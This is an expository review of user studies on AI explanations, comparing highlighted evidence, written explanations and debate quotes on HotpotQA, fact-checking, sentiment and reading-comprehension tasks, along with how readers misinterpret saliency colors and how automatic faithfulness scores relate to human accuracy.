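Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, asked whether the usual HotpotQA scores reflect how much explanations help readers. In one example, a system answers correctly and selects one of the two necessary sentences, but not the one that contains the answer. Its explanation gets an F1 of 0.5, although a reader can't use it to check the answer.

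The study compared three systems. The baseline predicts the answer and the supporting sentences separately. "Select and forget" chooses sentences first, then erases its internal representations of the others before answering. Information from the unselected sentences may still affect the answer, because the network processes the whole text before erasing anything. The third system is the baseline with an extra loss term in training that ties the answer to the selected sentences.

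They also proposed a fact-removal score:

score = changed(selected) / (1 + changed(unselected))

Here changed(selected) is the share of answers that change when up to four selected sentences are removed, and changed(unselected) is the same share for unselected sentences. The baseline's shares are 0.771 and 0.164, which gives a score of 0.66.

Forty participants each judged whether 25 answers were correct. Each participant saw either one system's answers and sentences or the correct answers with the human-marked sentences.

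| | Baseline | Select and forget | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Share of human-marked sentences found | 85.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Fact-removal score | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Readers' correct judgments, compared with baseline | – | +9.2% | +10.8% |
| Wrong answers readers accepted, compared with baseline | – | −9.3% | −6.4% |

Joint F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse order of how often readers judged their answers correctly. The fact-removal score did better, since the system it scored highest was also the one whose wrong answers readers accepted least often. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to readers' judgments would match or exactly reverse their ranking a third of the time. The study also had only about ten readers per system. It therefore gives good reason to doubt joint F1 but weak support for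 any particular replacement.

Readers judged answers correctly most often when they saw the human-marked sentences. But those sentences always came with the correct answer, so someone who accepted every answer without reading would have had a perfect score. The result therefore doesn't show that the marked sentences helped anyone follow how the facts combine.

### Marked text against written explanations

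*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways to support an answer from Wikipedia: the sentence that contains it, the whole passage, and a one-sentence summary written by a person. Each of the seven conditions had 75 crowd workers. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Every condition with evidence also gave the system's confidence.

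| What workers received | Correct decisions, spoken | Correct decisions, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | – |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Plus a summary | 71.3% | – |
| Plus the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Plus the sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |

In speech, the extracted sentence clearly beat confidence alone, but the summary did not significantly beat it. The summary was as long as the sentence but contained more information, which may have made it harder to follow by ear. González and colleagues didn't test summaries on screen, where people can reread them, so the result doesn't show which format is better for readers. The experiment also favored evidence somewhat, because the researchers had removed questions that the system answered correctly but with evidence that didn't justify the answer.

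Even on screen, workers accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passage and 32% with the sentence. One question asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, and the system answered 30. Its evidence said that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many workers accepted the wrong answer although the evidence contained the right one. Overlapping words of this kind accounted for 30–35% of the errors that González and colleagues analyzed. Another 60–65% involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question.

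In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions. Some workers read ten retrieved paragraphs, while others read a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs.

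Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for workers who saw only the claim. Workers needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 with the explanation. The difference appears when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
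|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Which format does better on average therefore depends on how often the model is right. If that share is a, and readers otherwise behave as they did here, the two formats tie when:

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

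This gives a ≈ 0.70. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its explanations did slightly better. Experimenters often choose the share of items that the model gets right. It was 50% in González and colleagues' study and about 70% in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people check answers about science news. Average accuracies from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

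The comparison isn't entirely fair to written explanations. They came with a verdict and the paragraphs didn't, so some of the overreliance may have been on the verdict. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder, since workers without help were less accurate on them. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser tool that highlights text on web pages, avoids this second problem in its test with 92 participants. One group gets the right answer to a task and the other gets a wrong answer to the same task, so the difficulty is the same for both.

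Written explanations have an advantage over highlights when they contain a visible mistake. In one explanation, ChatGPT treated the fact that Neptune has 14 moons as contradicting a claim that it has more than 13. Highlighting "14" and "13" would have hidden that error. When workers who saw only an explanation correctly rejected its verdict, their most common reason (40.7% of the time) was that the explanation contradicted itself.

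Passages were also a poor guide when the reason for a verdict was something missing from the text. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A worker who had both the paragraphs and the explanation found only a couple of tours in the articles but still judged the claim true, even though the explanation listed nine tours and stated that there were no others in the evidence.

Citations offer both formats at once. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. Si and colleagues' results are similar for wrong answers. Adding the paragraphs raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but with 16 workers per condition, this difference could be due to chance. Sources can help only if people read them, and in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants opened an average of only 1.1 to 1.6 source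 cards per response.

### When readers already have the text

Highlights may do less for someone who can easily read the whole input. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), about 100 crowd workers per condition labeled 50 beer reviews as positive or negative. Workers were 82% accurate without help, and the model was 84% accurate. Workers reached 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when the words that most affected the prediction were also highlighted.

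Book reviews gave similar results. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers didn't significantly improve on those from LIME, and marking words for both labels was no better than marking words for the predicted one. Marking words for the predicted label improved accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, it reduced accuracy on the beer reviews but improved it on the book reviews, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were easier to notice.

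Bansal and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, which had often found that explanations helped, the model was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

They also tested 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, which require logical reasoning. For these they used written explanations, because highlighting the input may not show a contradiction. The explanations, adapted from a preparation book or written by a researcher, didn't improve these readers' accuracy compared with confidence alone either.

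Highlights did help when readers had too much text to read in the time they had. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a passage, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Some workers had only the passage. Others also had one to three short quotes supporting each answer, and could click on a quote to find it in the passage. A third condition added a written argument for each answer.

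The researchers chose the wrong answers in different ways, so they report a range for each condition. Accuracy was 62.5–70.2% with the passage alone, 72.3–74.0% with quotes, and 67.7–71.7% with quotes and arguments. The quotes also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54. They helped even though half supported a wrong answer, probably because they led people to the relevant parts of the story. The arguments added no clear benefit, and about a quarter of the workers surveyed said they didn't trust them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) later found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

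### How people misread highlights

Many highlights use darker colors for more important words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people understand these colors as intended. They randomly colored words in 150 short review sentences and asked 50 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was "to the model". Because the colors were random, any effect of the words themselves on the ratings came from the readers.

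Color had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but other factors also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to longer words filling larger colored boxes. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than neutral ones, and words in longer sentences got lower ratings. One worker gave a red period only 3 out of 7, unsure why punctuation would matter, even though the color marked it as important.

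Schuff and colleagues repeated the test with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English-speaking workers and scores from a real attribution method. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. Capital letters and a word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found effects of word length and capitalization, using Wikipedia sentences and Shapley-style scores.

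Replacing the colors with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A highlight without shades should also avoid some of these problems, but readers can still discount a marked word that seems irrelevant. This is a particular problem for faithful highlights, which are most informative when a model relies on something no person would.

### Helpful but unfaithful

Readers can benefit from marked text that reveals nothing about a model. The quotes in the science-fiction experiment came from freelance writers, who earned a bonus whenever someone chose the answer they had argued for. In *QED* (2020), researchers wrote explanations by hand for an imaginary model and asked people to judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. Linking phrases in the question to phrases in the evidence improved their accuracy, though González and colleagues call the gain marginal. Neither experiment could test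 faithfulness, because the explanations did not describe a real model's reasoning.

High automatic scores don't guarantee that readers will benefit. LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness for every ERASER dataset, but in a study by Bansal and colleagues, its highlights didn't make workers more accurate than showing them the model's confidence alone.

A faithful highlight can make readers less accurate. When the model that relies on "I'm" correctly labels the film review negative, a reader who sees only that word highlighted may reject the label. An unfaithful highlight on "extraordinarily horrendous" would lead the reader to accept the label, so it would score better on the measure most of these experiments use.

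The faithful rationale helps when the next review contains "I'm going to see it again". A reader who saw "I'm" highlighted can predict that the model will wrongly classify this review as negative, while a reader who saw "extraordinarily horrendous" highlighted has no reason to expect a mistake. None of these experiments asked readers to make such predictions.
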